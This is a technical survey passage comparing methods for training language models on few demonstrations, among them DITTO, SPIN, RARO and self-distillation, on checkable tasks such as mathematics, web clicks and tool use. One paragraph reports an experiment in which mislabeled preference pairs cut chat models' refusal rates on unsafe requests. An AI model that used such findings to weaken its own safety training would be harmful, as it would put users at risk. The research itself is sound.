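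A distance reward gives useful feedback to a model that has found the right button but clicks slightly beside it. In the flight example, however, the noon flight's "Select" button might be 80 pixels below the correct one. Clicking it would book the wrong flight but still earn a distance reward of 0.92. WEPO would use that button as one of its main examples of a mistake.

LPO raised step success on new Mind2Web tasks from 38.2% after SFT to 49.5%. Most of this gain probably came from better choices of operation rather than better aim, because the operation score rose by 19 points and element accuracy by only 4. Models trained from the same starting model with three other reward rules reached between 24.9% and 46.6%, so LPO beat the best of them by about 3 points. Hu and colleagues say the method depends on large datasets with precisely marked positions, which makes it a poor fit for a handful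 of demonstrations.

### Training on a few dozen demonstrations

Preference training is now common for models that operate screens. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), the developers of the UI-TARS agent built preference pairs from successful and failed attempts, and Agent Q used a search procedure to generate training data. Agent Q's approach raised a Llama model's success rate at booking on real websites from 18.6% to 81.7%. These methods replace human demonstrations with many attempts.

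Some studies use much smaller datasets. *Mobile GUI Agent Privacy Personalization with Trajectory Induced Preference Optimization* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a phone agent trained on 151 tasks. People carried out each task twice, once as a privacy-conscious user and once as a user who cared more about convenience. But both recordings complete the task, so the pairs teach the agent whose habits to follow, which is again a subjective preference.

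*When and What to Teach* by Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) is the closest study to a few-shot test on a checkable web task. A small model, Qwen2.5-3B, works through a series of web tasks. When it fails one, GPT-4o tries the same task, and if GPT-4o succeeds, the small model is trained on the result before the next task. SFT uses only GPT-4o's successful attempt, while DPO pairs it with the small model's failed attempt as the worse example. SimPO is a variant of DPO without a reference model.

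The table shows how many tasks the small model completed on its first try, with the approximate number of training updates in brackets. Each update uses one demonstration. MiniWoB consists of short exercises such as filling in forms, and TimeWarp is the collection of websites in designs from different eras.

| Training | MiniWoB, 125 tasks | TimeWarp, 150 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 14 |
| SFT | 29 (53) | 17 (54) |
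| DPO | 37.5 (45) | 41 (39) |
| SimPO | 44.5 (37) | 50 (30) |

DPO and SimPO did much better than SFT with fewer demonstrations. The totals understate what the model had learned by the end, since they include tasks it attempted before seeing any demonstrations. A few dozen demonstrations are more than DITTO's seven, but far fewer than WEPO's thousand.

SFT's failure is suspicious, though, because SFT on a site's training set clearly improved two other small models on TimeWarp in Ishmam and colleagues' experiments. SFT may need more demonstrations than Zhang and colleagues gave it, or their settings may have suited it badly. Either would mean that the advantage of DPO and SimPO is exaggerated. The demonstrations also came from GPT-4o, and a person's recordings might be less consistent.

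Zhang and colleagues depart from DITTO in two ways that matter for a checkable task. First, they reset the reference model before every update. This was the change that hurt DITTO most on student essays, but their model kept improving. Second, they form a pair only after the small model has failed and GPT-4o has succeeded. DITTO doesn't check for success, so it would rank the demonstration above the model's attempt even if the attempt had completed the task.

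## What happens to DITTO's comparisons when answers are right or wrong

DITTO ranks each demonstration above the model's own answers without checking whether those answers are correct. On a checkable task, where a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and an incorrect one earns 0, many of these rankings can be false.

### True on average but false in many pairs

If every demonstration is correct, their average reward is 1 and no model can do better, so DITTO's assumption about average rewards holds. But DPO trains on individual pairs, each of which labels a demonstration as better than a sample. When the sample is also correct, the two have the same reward and the label is false.

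The writing benchmark's settings of seven demonstrations and ten samples for each give 70 pairs per round. A model that is right 60% of the time gives about 42 correct answers, all of which DITTO wrongly marks as worse than the demonstrations. Only about 28 pairs compare a right answer with a wrong one. The share of false comparisons grows as the model improves, reaching about 63 of the 70 pairs at 90% accuracy.

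The intermodel pairs, which rank newer samples above older ones, can put a wrong answer above a right one. If accuracy is 60% in both rounds and the samples are independent, this happens in 24% of intermodel pairs (0.4 × 0.6), and the right answer ranks above the wrong one equally often. In the other 52%, both answers are right or both are wrong. Intermodel pairs make up only a tenth of all pairs, and the model learns something about correctness from them only if its accuracy rises from round to round.

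Shaikh and colleagues defend the ranking in an appendix, noting that it worked well in practice and that the loss on individual pairs is an upper bound on the loss from comparing average rewards. But their experience comes from writing tasks, where exact ties are rare.

### What DPO does with two correct answers

The effect of a false pair depends on how the two answers differ. To lower the loss on one pair, DPO changes the model's weights in the direction

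$$\beta\, s\,\bigl[\nabla \log \pi(y_w) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l)\bigr]$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the probability the model gives to an answer, $y_w$ is the demonstration and $y_l$ is the sample. The factor $s$ starts at one half and shrinks as the model learns the pair. The first term in the bracket raises the demonstration's probability and the second lowers the sample's.

If the sample is the same string as the demonstration, the two terms cancel and the pair has no effect. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the extreme case for SPIN, the earlier method that DITTO resembles. Once the model's samples match the demonstrations, SPIN's loss becomes a constant that every possible model minimises, and training can become unstable. To fix this, the paper also ranks current samples above those of the original model, which is close to what DITTO's intermodel pairs already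 do.

If the sample is correct but worded differently from the demonstration, their terms in the loss don't fully cancel. Suppose the question is what three £4 tickets cost, the demonstration is "3 × 4 = 12, so £12", and the sample is "4 + 4 + 4 = 12, so £12". An answer's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it, so any opening the two answers share cancels and training acts from the first difference onward. Here, training makes the model less likely to begin by adding, although adding works just as well.

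The factor $s$ does little to limit this. With DITTO's $\beta$ of 0.05, a tenfold rise in the demonstration's probability relative to the sample's lowers $s$ only from 0.50 to 0.47. According to *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024), when two answers truly tie, so that half of all judgments favour each, the ideal model keeps their relative probability the same as in the reference model. DITTO's judgments always favour the demonstration, so the loss keeps rewarding a larger gap, and only the short training run stops the gap from growing.

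Chen and colleagues also measured how near-ties affect DPO. They had a model write 32 translations of each sentence and scored them automatically. One set of training pairs contrasted the best and worst translations, and another contrasted two with almost the same score. Adding the near-ties to the clear pairs made the translations worse in nearly every comparison and kept the model closer to the reference model.

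The damage may still be smaller than the count of 42 suggests, because pushing down all of a model's own answers has no effect on average. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove this for a version of SPIN in which $s$ is constant. The average push on the samples is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y) = \sum_y \nabla \pi(y) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

since the probabilities of all answers must add up to one. The pushes against correct and incorrect samples cancel, leaving only the pull toward the demonstrations, which is ordinary SFT.

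Unlike this version, DITTO estimates the average from only ten samples, uses them for ten training steps, and also brings back samples from earlier in training. Some of these differences presumably helped on the writing tasks, where DITTO beat SFT. But the model still gets no information about which of its answers were correct, so it is unclear why the extra pairs should improve accuracy on a checkable task.

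### Clicks and long solutions

A click is a short string, such as an element's number and the word "click". If the model chooses the same element as the person, it usually produces the same string. The 42 false pairs would then have no effect on training, and the other 28 would train the model against real mistakes. DITTO's false pairs are therefore nearly harmless for bare clicks, though they waste computation.

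DITTO's comparisons matter more when a page has equivalent elements or a site offers several routes, because DITTO then trains the model away from actions that work. Many agents also write out their reasoning before they act, so a model output that ends in the same click as the demonstration still differs from it in most of its words. DITTO then trains the model to make that output less likely.

Long mathematical solutions are almost never identical, so all 42 false pairs would affect the model. The model would learn from them to write solutions the way the demonstrator does. This could help if the demonstrator's method is more reliable than the model's, but it could also do harm, because an expert may skip steps that a small model has to write down to get the arithmetic right.

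### What the theorem says about perfect demonstrations

Shaikh and colleagues' proof that DITTO can exceed its demonstrator does not apply when the demonstrations are all correct. Such demonstrations already earn the maximum average reward of 1, so the proof's condition can never hold.

A demonstrator who is right 90% of the time leaves the model some room to do better, but DITTO's ranking works against that improvement. Suppose one of the seven demonstrations is wrong. A model with 60% accuracy gets about six out of ten answers to that prompt right, and DITTO ranks the demonstrator's wrong answer above all six.

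Correct demonstrations already score 100%, so any gain has to appear on new prompts. A model that solves 60% of new problems might solve 70% after training, which would still be useful. The theorem doesn't help predict this because it doesn't cover how well training on seven prompts generalises to others.

### Discarding correct samples

One remedy is to compare each sample's result with the demonstrated result and discard the matches, as Agentic-DPO does for web actions. In the example, this removes the 42 false pairs and keeps the 28 true ones. It also changes the calculation above. With a constant $s$ and fresh samples, the average push now covers only the wrong answers:

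$$\sum_{y\ \text{wrong}} \pi(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y) = \nabla P(\text{wrong})$$

Training against these samples directly lowers the total probability of a wrong answer, $P(\text{wrong})$. The comparisons then contain information about correctness that SFT on the demonstrations doesn't use.

The filter needs a result that a program can extract from the answer and compare. For a click, this is the element and the operation. For mathematics, it is the final answer, and the program has to recognise that 0.5 and 1/2 are equal. In *Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a checking program handled most of the mathematics answers, but a 70-billion-parameter language model had to judge the rest. On a website with several valid routes, the program should check the final state instead of the clicks.

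The method also needs enough mistakes to learn from. At 95% accuracy, 70 samples contain only three or four, so the training program would have to sample more answers, or the person would have to demonstrate harder problems.

With this filter, DITTO becomes a different kind of method because it needs a checker. Shaikh and colleagues contrast the original DITTO with STaR, which trains a model on its own outputs after checking that they are correct, and they stress that DITTO needs no signal besides the demonstrations. The filtered version still needs no extra labels from the user, because each demonstration supplies the answer to its own prompt. But developers who have a checker can also use the 42 correct samples as good examples, so a fair test would let the SFT baseline train on those samples too.

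It is unclear how much the filter would help, because DPO can tolerate many false labels. Lee and colleagues collected a 4-billion-parameter model's solutions to 3,500 mathematics problems and built four sets of pairs from them: right over wrong, right over right, wrong over wrong, and wrong over right. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on each set. All four sets, including wrong over right, raised its mathematics score from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, and right over wrong raised it the most.

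Lee and colleagues conclude that much of what the model learns comes from the quality of the reasoning, independent of the final answer. This doesn't fully explain the reversed pairs, since wrong solutions presumably contain worse reasoning on average. Some of the small gain may come from an effect of DPO training that has little to do with which answer is better.

Another experiment in the study comes closer to DITTO's premise. It ranked a 7-billion-parameter model's solutions above those of a 3-billion-parameter model without checking any of them. DPO on these pairs improved the trained model about as much as DPO on checked solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, while SFT on the 7-billion-parameter model's solutions made the trained model worse. So a ranking that is correct only on average can work on mathematics. But the study used thousands of problems, so individual errors could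 average out, which is much less likely with seven demonstrations.

### When DPO makes correct answers less likely

DPO can make the preferred answer less likely even when every label is right. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement. It is benign if the lost probability goes to equally good answers and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

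They produced the catastrophic kind with one prompt and one-word answers. When they trained a 1-billion-parameter model to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. The model represents each word as a vector, and DPO favours words whose vectors point in the direction of "No" minus "Never". The subtraction removes much of what the two words have in common, including their negative meaning, so the result can point closer to "Yes".

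For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a score that predicts the problem. Let $h_k^+$ be the model's internal vector just before it produces token $k$ of the preferred answer, and $h_k^-$ the same for the other answer. The centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) is

$$\Bigl\langle \sum_k h_k^+,\ \sum_k h_k^- \Bigr\rangle - \Bigl\| \sum_k h_k^+ \Bigr\|^2$$

The first term is large when the two sums point in the same direction, so a high score means the model represents the answers similarly. On a standard preference dataset, training on pairs with higher scores lowered the preferred answers' probability more, while training on the lowest-scoring pairs raised it.

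Pal and colleagues had earlier attributed displacement to pairs with nearly identical wording. According to *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), they observed that DPO can lose accuracy on pairs that differ by only a few edits. Their method, Smaug, adds a term to the loss that keeps the preferred answer's probability high. Razin and colleagues tested whether the number of edits predicted which pairs caused displacement and found that it did not, at least in general chat data.

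Their experiment on refusals is the closest parallel to DITTO's false pairs. To train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests more often, they sampled two replies to each request and marked a refusal as better than a non-refusal. For over 70% of the requests, however, both replies were refusals, so they used a reward model to rank them, and a good reply was marked as worse. Training on these pairs lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%.

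The parallel isn't exact because both replies in that case came from the model, whereas DITTO's better answer comes from a person and may be quite unlike what the model writes. But DITTO's brief SFT makes the samples more like the demonstrations, and short answers to the same problem may be similar anyway.

In the refusal experiment, refusal rates rose instead of falling when Razin and colleagues trained on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores. Adding an SFT term to the loss also raised the rates, but by less. DITTO uses SFT only before the comparisons begin, so keeping an SFT term throughout training would be a simple precaution on a checkable task. Agentic-DPO has such a term.

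Discarding correct samples would remove DITTO's equivalent of the two-refusal pairs, but some risk would remain. If a right and a wrong click differ only in the last token of the element's number, the earlier tokens cancel and the pair reduces to the one-word case, so probability could move to a third element. WEPO's higher accuracy suggests that this doesn't usually outweigh the benefit, at least with thousands of recorded steps.

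Long solutions carry a different risk, because a sharp drop in one token's probability is enough to make the whole solution improbable. A solution's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces a significant part of the displacement to a few tokens with such drops. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found the effect on test prompts too, outside the training data. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites four earlier papers in which DPO tended to reduce performance on mathematics and reasoning, and notes that only a few responses to such problems are correct. Lee and colleagues' gains show that the reduction isn't inevitable.

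### Judging an answer and producing one

DITTO might still have an advantage over SFT because it trains on fresh samples. Swamy and colleagues investigated why such training often beats training on a fixed set of comparisons. In theory it shouldn't, because a model's own samples contain no new information about what people prefer.

One experiment compared two ways of training models to summarise text. Both used the DPO loss and began from the same SFT model. One trained directly on a fixed set of preference pairs. The other used those pairs to train a reward model, then had the language model write 25 summaries for each prompt and paired the highest-scoring summary with the lowest-scoring one. The second method had a win rate 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed about the same with less data.

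Swamy and colleagues' explanation is that judging a summary is easier than writing one. The reward model can learn a fairly simple rule from the comparisons, and the language model then only has to search for summaries that satisfy it. A reward model much smaller than the language model picked out good summaries about as well as one of the same size, which supports this explanation. Other explanations had less support. For instance, nearly tripling the number of prompts for the fresh samples barely changed the win rate.

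The explanation also predicts when the advantage should disappear. With two-word summaries, writing is about as easy as judging, and fresh samples added only about one point. Another test scored summaries by how many words they shared, in order, with a particular human-written one. A judge needs to know the human summary to apply this rule, and anyone who knows it can write it out. Fresh samples brought no improvement in this test.

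A single click resembles both of these cases because it is very short and, on Mind2Web, counts as correct only if it matches the recorded action. Fresh samples should therefore help little with choosing one click, but more with writing a long mathematical solution or completing a whole booking, where checking the outcome is much easier than reaching it.

However, unfiltered DITTO lacks a separate judge, the most important part of this explanation. A reward model trained on seven demonstrations would probably be poor, but on a checkable task a program can judge the answers. The filter that discards correct samples would add such a judge to DITTO.

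*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) disputes part of this reasoning. A model trained with DPO can also judge answers, with each answer's reward calculated from how much training changed its probability. Such judges are often less accurate than separate reward models, and one proposed reason is that they have to learn to produce correct answers as well as recognise them. The paper proves that they don't have to. A model can give every correct answer a reward at least $\delta$ higher than every incorrect one while its chance of producing a correct answer grows by no more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With DITTO's $\beta$ and a $\delta$ of 0.1, that factor is about 7.4, which would raise a chance of one in a million to only about one in 135,000.

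Razin and colleagues confirmed this with routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start, which are easy to check but hard to find. After training, a 1-billion-parameter model told valid routes from invalid ones on new networks with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model, but it could not produce a single valid route. They attribute the usual weakness of models that judge answers without a separate reward model to reliance on particular words, so raising the reward of one answer may not raise, and can lower, the reward of another with the same meaning.

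This challenges Swamy and colleagues' account of why separate reward models judge better, but it doesn't overturn their finding that fresh samples helped with long summaries and barely helped with two-word ones. It also exposes a risk for DITTO, because the two answers in each of the 42 false pairs are equally correct and differ mainly in wording. A model could learn to recognise the demonstrator's wording in all 70 pairs without solving any more new problems than before.

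## Learning from demonstrations on mathematics, science and tool-use tasks

No published experiment appears to have tested DITTO on a task with checkable answers. The closest evidence comes from a baseline in *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025), a study of how models learn to reason. Like DITTO, the baseline starts with SFT and then ranks expert answers above the model's own unchecked ones. It did no better than SFT on arithmetic puzzles and did worse than SFT on mathematics problems, although it sometimes helped the same models write poetry. Other ways of combining demonstrations with a model's own output have clearly beaten SFT on checkable tasks, but they used thousands of demonstrations rather than a handful.

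### SPIN: the same comparisons with 50,000 demonstrations

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced SPIN, which Shaikh and colleagues used as a baseline for DITTO. In each round, the model answers every prompt once, and training then favours the demonstration over the model's answer. The loss is DPO's, except that the reference model is always the model from the previous round. Shaikh and colleagues gave DITTO a fixed reference model and intermodel pairs because SPIN was designed for thousands of demonstrations.

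Chen and colleagues started from a version of Mistral 7B already trained with SFT on 200,000 general conversations from UltraChat. They used 50,000 of these conversations as demonstrations and ran SPIN for four rounds. They call the demonstrations human-annotated data, but OpenAI's models generated them. The table shows scores on school mathematics (GSM8K), science questions (ARC), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), and an average that also includes two tests of common sense.

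| Training | GSM8K | ARC | TruthfulQA | MMLU | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.8 | 60.4 | 43.7 | 60.9 | 58.1 |
| One more pass of SFT | 25.9 | 57.8 | 44.4 | 57.9 | 57.2 |
| SPIN, one round | 35.1 | 63.4 | 49.2 | 60.0 | 60.8 |
| SPIN, four rounds | 39.0 | 65.9 | 54.9 | 60.0 | 63.2 |
| DPO on 62,000 rated pairs | 33.4 | 63.7 | 55.2 | 58.5 | 61.3 |

More SFT on the same conversations made the model slightly worse, while SPIN raised its mathematics score by 12 points. But the training data were general conversations, so these gains on tasks the model wasn't trained for don't show that SPIN would beat SFT if the demonstrations were solved mathematics problems. DITTO damaged coding, but the SPIN results show that training a model against its own output needn't damage other abilities, at least when the demonstrations are numerous and varied.

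The gain in mathematics doesn't seem to depend on demonstrations either. Training the same model with DPO on pairs of chatbot replies rated by GPT-4 raised its GSM8K score by almost seven points. *Insights into Alignment* (Saeidi, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern after training this model with DPO and three of its variants. Mathematics scores improved, most with the KTO variant, but reasoning scores changed little and MMLU scores fell slightly. Neither study's comparisons include Mistral 7B before its UltraChat training, so some of the improvement in mathematics could come from restoring an ability that this training had suppressed.

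SPIN's theory also makes clear what the method aims for. Let $p_{\text{data}}(y)$ be the probability of answer $y$ among the demonstrations, and $\pi_t(y)$ its probability under the model in round $t$. If training finds the exact minimum of the loss, the next model is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y)}{\pi_t(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose a problem can be solved by addition or multiplication, 60% of the demonstrations use multiplication, and the model uses it half the time. With $\beta = 1$, the next model would use multiplication 60% of the time, as the demonstrators do. With $\beta = 0.1$, which Chen and colleagues used for the first three rounds, the formula gives 98%. With $\beta = 5$, which they used for the last round, it gives 52%. Actual training stops well short of the exact minimum, so the overshoot at $\beta = 0.1$ would be smaller. For any $\beta$,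 though, training settles only when the model uses each method as often as the demonstrators do, even if both methods always give the right answer.

An answer can resemble the demonstrations and still be wrong. For a prompt about the economy of Horsham, an English town, the demonstration gives no figures and refers the user to official statistics. After three rounds of SPIN, the model still answered with precise growth forecasts, which it attributed to a 2019 report by the accounting firm PwC. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of demonstrations limits what SPIN can achieve.

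### Ranking expert answers above the model's own

Cai and colleagues' baseline, which they call iterative DPO, is a better test of DITTO's idea because the model is trained and tested on the same task. It starts with a model trained with SFT on expert answers. In each of three rounds, the model answers every question once, and DPO trains it to prefer the expert's answer to its own, even when its own is correct.

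They tested it on two checkable tasks. In Countdown, the model has to combine four whole numbers into an expression equal to 24. GPT-5 wrote the solutions to the 131,000 puzzles, 1,024 of which were used for testing. DeepMath has about 103,000 mathematics problems of many kinds, with 635 more for testing. In a third task, which has no right answers, the model had to write a poem from a short description. The expert demonstrations were about 40,000 published poems, and GPT-5 scored the model's poems out of 100.

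The table compares iterative DPO with SFT and two other methods on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. RARO is Cai and colleagues' own method. The last column gives the results of reinforcement learning with a program that checks each answer.

| Task and model size | No training | SFT | Iterative DPO, best round | RARO | With a checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5B | 2.0 | 40.7 | 40.4 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
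| DeepMath, 1.5B | 29.6 | 35.7 | 33.0 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| DeepMath, 3B | 39.4 | 39.0 | 34.2 | 49.1 | 55.8 |
| DeepMath, 7B | 44.2 | 42.3 | 36.9 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Poetry, 1.5B | 35.0 | 53.7 | 48.6 | 67.8 | – |
| Poetry, 3B | 46.5 | 57.4 | 69.8 | 71.9 | – |
| Poetry, 7B | 54.0 | 65.4 | 66.5 | 77.3 | – |

Iterative DPO never beat SFT on a checkable task. On DeepMath it trailed by 3 to 5 points, and the two larger models scored lower with it than with no training. Each score has a standard deviation of about 2 points, so the smallest gap could be due to chance, but all three gaps favor SFT, even though the table shows only the best of iterative DPO's three rounds. On Countdown, accuracy fell from 40.4% after the first round to 32.5% after the second and 32.2% after the third. In DITTO's writing tests, by contrast, four rounds were clearly better than one.

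On poetry, iterative DPO raised the 3-billion-parameter model's score by 12 points over SFT, made little difference to the largest model's score, and lowered the smallest model's by 5 points. So the procedure sometimes improved writing but never mathematics, as one would expect if Verma and colleagues' doubt is justified.

Iterative DPO is still an imperfect test of DITTO. It used one sample per question, while DITTO uses ten and did clearly better with ten than with two. It had no replay or intermodel pairs, and its SFT stage ran for up to four passes through the data, whereas DITTO stops early. It also had thousands of times as many demonstrations. More demonstrations should make a method more reliable, so for DITTO to succeed with seven, the features Iterative DPO lacked would have to make up for having far less data.

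On Countdown, false comparisons could explain the decline. After SFT, the model solved about 41% of new puzzles. If it did equally well on the training puzzles, about two in five of the first round's pairs ranked one correct expression above another. In some of these pairs, the two expressions would have been identical and the comparison would have had no effect, but many puzzles allow the same solution to be written in several ways.

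The explanation fits DeepMath less well. Cai and colleagues left out the dataset's worked solutions and used only the final answers as demonstrations. A model trained on these presumably gives only final answers too, so most of its correct samples would be identical to the demonstration, and pairing the two would have no effect on training. Nearly all the remaining pairs would rank a right answer above a wrong one, yet accuracy still fell. Likelihood displacement is a possible cause, but the study doesn't report the probabilities needed to confirm it.

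### A critic that can declare a tie

RARO, short for Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization, uses the same demonstrations and doesn't check answers either, but it beat SFT in every test. It trains one language model for two roles:

1. As the policy, the model reasons about a question and gives an answer. It does this 16 times per question.
2. As the critic, it sees the question with two answers, one from the expert and one from the policy. It doesn't know which is which. After reasoning about them, it picks the one it believes is the expert's or declares a tie.
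3. The critic earns 1 point for picking the expert's answer, 0.55 for a tie and nothing for a wrong choice.
4. The policy earns 1 point if the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's, 0.6 for a tie and nothing if the critic picks the expert's.

Training with GRPO then makes each role's better-scoring outputs more likely. Under these rewards, which apply to the two mathematical tasks, the critic does best to declare a tie unless it is more than 55% sure which answer is the expert's. If the policy finds a correct solution that differs from the expert's, the critic should declare a tie, and the policy earns 0.6 points. A wrong answer that the critic recognises earns nothing, so training favours the correct one. Iterative DPO, like DITTO, would count both answers as worse than the demonstration.

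During training, the critic settled at declaring a tie for about 70% of pairs. Cai and colleagues removed parts of the method in turn and measured the smallest model's accuracy on DeepMath, where the full method scored 41.3% and SFT scored 35.7%. Accuracy was 38.6% without the tie option and 36.9% when the critic judged answers one at a time instead of in pairs. Without the critic's reasoning, accuracy was 35.9%, because the critic then declared a tie every time. When the critic wasn't also trained on old answers, the policy learned to cycle through tricks that the critic had forgotten, and accuracy fell to 35.4%.

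RARO's lead over SFT comes partly from letting the model reason before it answers. On Countdown, the SFT model scored 40.7% whether it could write 256 tokens or 4,096, so it evidently answered almost at once. RARO scored 33.1% with 256 tokens, 40.9% with 512 and 61.3% with 4,096. In one example, the model had to use 19, 11, 48 and 6, and it found 48 / (19 − (11 + 6)) on its twentieth attempt. It learned to search this way without seeing it demonstrated, because searching led to answers that the critic couldn't tell from an expert's.

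Two other baselines also allowed reasoning without a checker. In one, the model wrote an explanation for each expert answer and was then trained with SFT on the explanations and answers. The other used reinforcement learning to reward reasoning that made the expert's answer more probable. On DeepMath, the largest model scored 48.6% and 49.3% with these methods, better than SFT but well short of RARO's 57.5%. On Countdown, they scored only 12.5% and 2.2%.

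The critic is also useful after training. When the 7-billion-parameter model wrote 16 answers to each DeepMath problem and the critic chose among them in a knockout tournament, accuracy rose to 68.4%. This is roughly what we would expect from Swamy and colleagues' explanation of why fresh samples help, since RARO has the separate judge that DITTO lacks. RARO was designed for tasks that no program can check, but its training was steadier on mathematics than on poetry, where the rewards kept fluctuating.

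RARO would probably not work with seven demonstrations. The critic could memorize the seven expert answers and identify them every time, whatever the policy wrote. All the policy's answers would then receive zero reward, and GRPO would have no training signal because it relies on differences in reward between answers to the same question. Even with a large dataset, RARO took more training steps than reinforcement learning with a checker, because the critic first had to learn to tell expert answers from the policy's. Cai and colleagues list this as a problem for future work.

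### Self-distillation: letting the model learn from its own reading of a demonstration

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses in-context learning instead of training a critic. Its method, Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT), uses the same model as both student and teacher. The student's prompt contains only the question, while the teacher's also contains a demonstration for that question and an instruction to answer in its own way. The student generates an answer, and the training program adjusts the student's weights to bring its next-token probabilities closer to the teacher's at every token of that answer.

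The justification starts from the same algebra as DPO, in which an output's reward depends on how much more probable the best possible model makes it than the current model does. Nobody has the best possible model, so SDFT assumes that the current model approximates it once it has seen a demonstration. Writing $c$ for the demonstration, the reward for an answer becomes

$$r(y) = \log \pi(y \mid x, c) - \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

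Each token in an answer gets its own reward, which is positive if the demonstration makes the model more likely to produce that token and negative if less likely. This lets the student learn where an answer went wrong.

In the earlier question about three £4 tickets, the demonstration uses multiplication. If the student begins "4 + 4 + 4" with probability 0.5, and the teacher, which has seen the demonstration, gives that beginning a probability of 0.4, the reward is log(0.4/0.5), or −0.22, a small penalty. If the student then has a 5% chance of writing the wrong total, 14, and the teacher only a 0.1% chance, the reward for that token is −3.9. The wrong total is therefore penalised much more than the choice to add, a distinction DITTO does not make.

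Shenfeld and colleagues tested SDFT on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three kinds of checkable task:

- **Science:** multiple-choice chemistry questions at undergraduate level. GPT-4o wrote the demonstrations, and the researchers kept only those with the correct answer.
- **Tool use:** choosing the correct call to a piece of software, given its documentation and a user's request. A program compared each call with the recorded one.
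- **Medicine:** open-ended clinical questions, with about 20,000 demonstrations for training. GPT-5-mini judged the answers to 1,000 test questions against reference answers.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers on each new task and, in brackets, the model's average score after training on six tests of earlier abilities, including HumanEval. "SFT with repair" adds a stage in which the model relearns from its original version on general prompts. DFT is a variant of SFT that reweights the demonstrations to imitate training on the model's own output.

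| Training | Science | Tool use | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 (65.5) | 42.9 (65.5) | 30.1 (65.5) |
| SFT | 66.2 (53.4) | 63.2 (56.0) | 35.5 (60.2) |
| SFT with repair | 66.0 (60.2) | 63.1 (63.7) | 35.6 (62.6) |
| DFT | 54.8 (60.2) | 64.2 (60.8) | 36.2 (64.0) |
| SDFT | 70.2 (64.5) | 70.6 (65.4) | 40.2 (65.4) |

SDFT beat SFT by four to seven points on the new tasks and kept almost all of the model's earlier abilities. The difference in retention was clearest in coding, where the model solved 65.8% of HumanEval problems before fine-tuning, 50.0% after SFT on tool use, and 68.3% after SDFT. SFT on demonstrations can therefore damage coding even without preference pairs, which makes it more plausible that DITTO's SFT stage contributed to its loss on HumanEval.

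SDFT also did better than SFT when the model had to learn new facts. Shenfeld and colleagues trained the model on questions and answers about natural disasters of 2025, which were too recent to be in its original training data. The model answered 80% of new questions about these disasters fully correctly after SFT and 89% after SDFT. On questions that required combining facts, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, it scored 80% after SFT and 98% after SDFT.

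In the tool-use task, the model chose the right call for 42% of requests on its own and for 100% when it acted as the teacher, with the demonstration in its prompt. The demonstration contained the right call, so the perfect score could have come from copying. The researchers read 50 of the teacher's explanations and found valid reasoning in all of them, which is some evidence against mere copying. Training on the student's own answers also helped, since a student trained on a fixed set of the teacher's answers did better than with ordinary SFT but worse than with SDFT.

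SDFT depends heavily on the model's ability to learn from its prompt. On the science questions, a 3-billion-parameter model did worse with SDFT than with SFT, while a 14-billion-parameter model did seven points better with SDFT. Cho and colleagues' prompt-based version of DITTO had the same limitation.

SDFT has another advantage when demonstrations contain answers without reasoning. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B-Think, a model that reasons at length before answering, on the medical data. SFT lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5% and shortened its responses by almost a third, because it learned from the short demonstrations to reason less. SDFT raised its accuracy to 43.7% and kept most of the reasoning. Learning to reason less may also explain why SFT on bare answers slightly lowered the larger Qwen models' scores on DeepMath.

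However, SDFT is difficult to use for broad changes in how a model writes. Shenfeld and colleagues found it difficult to turn a model that doesn't reason step by step into one that does. Learning a person's style also requires a broad change, so SDFT may suit checkable tasks better than the emails and essays for which DITTO was designed. The student can also learn odd patterns from the teacher, such as opening with "Based on the text..." when it has no text. SDFT takes about four times as long as SFT because the student has to write answers during training.

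A later theoretical analysis, *Learning without Overwriting* (2026), finds little difference between self-distillation and SFT when a model learns a single task. This conflicts with the lead of four to seven points, unless the experiments benefited from something the theory's assumptions leave out. *iSDFT* (2026) argues that SDFT treats the teacher as the complete solution, when the teacher might be better used as a direction. It lets the training target lie between the student and the teacher, which limits how much each demonstration can change the model.

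### When "few-shot" means 3,000 examples

*GEM* (Zhao, Bai and Zhao, 2025) reports results on mathematics for a preference method it describes as few-shot. It calls 3,000 preference pairs few-shot because ordinary preference training often uses 30,000 to more than 100,000. Even so, 3,000 pairs is over 400 times as many examples as DITTO used for each author.

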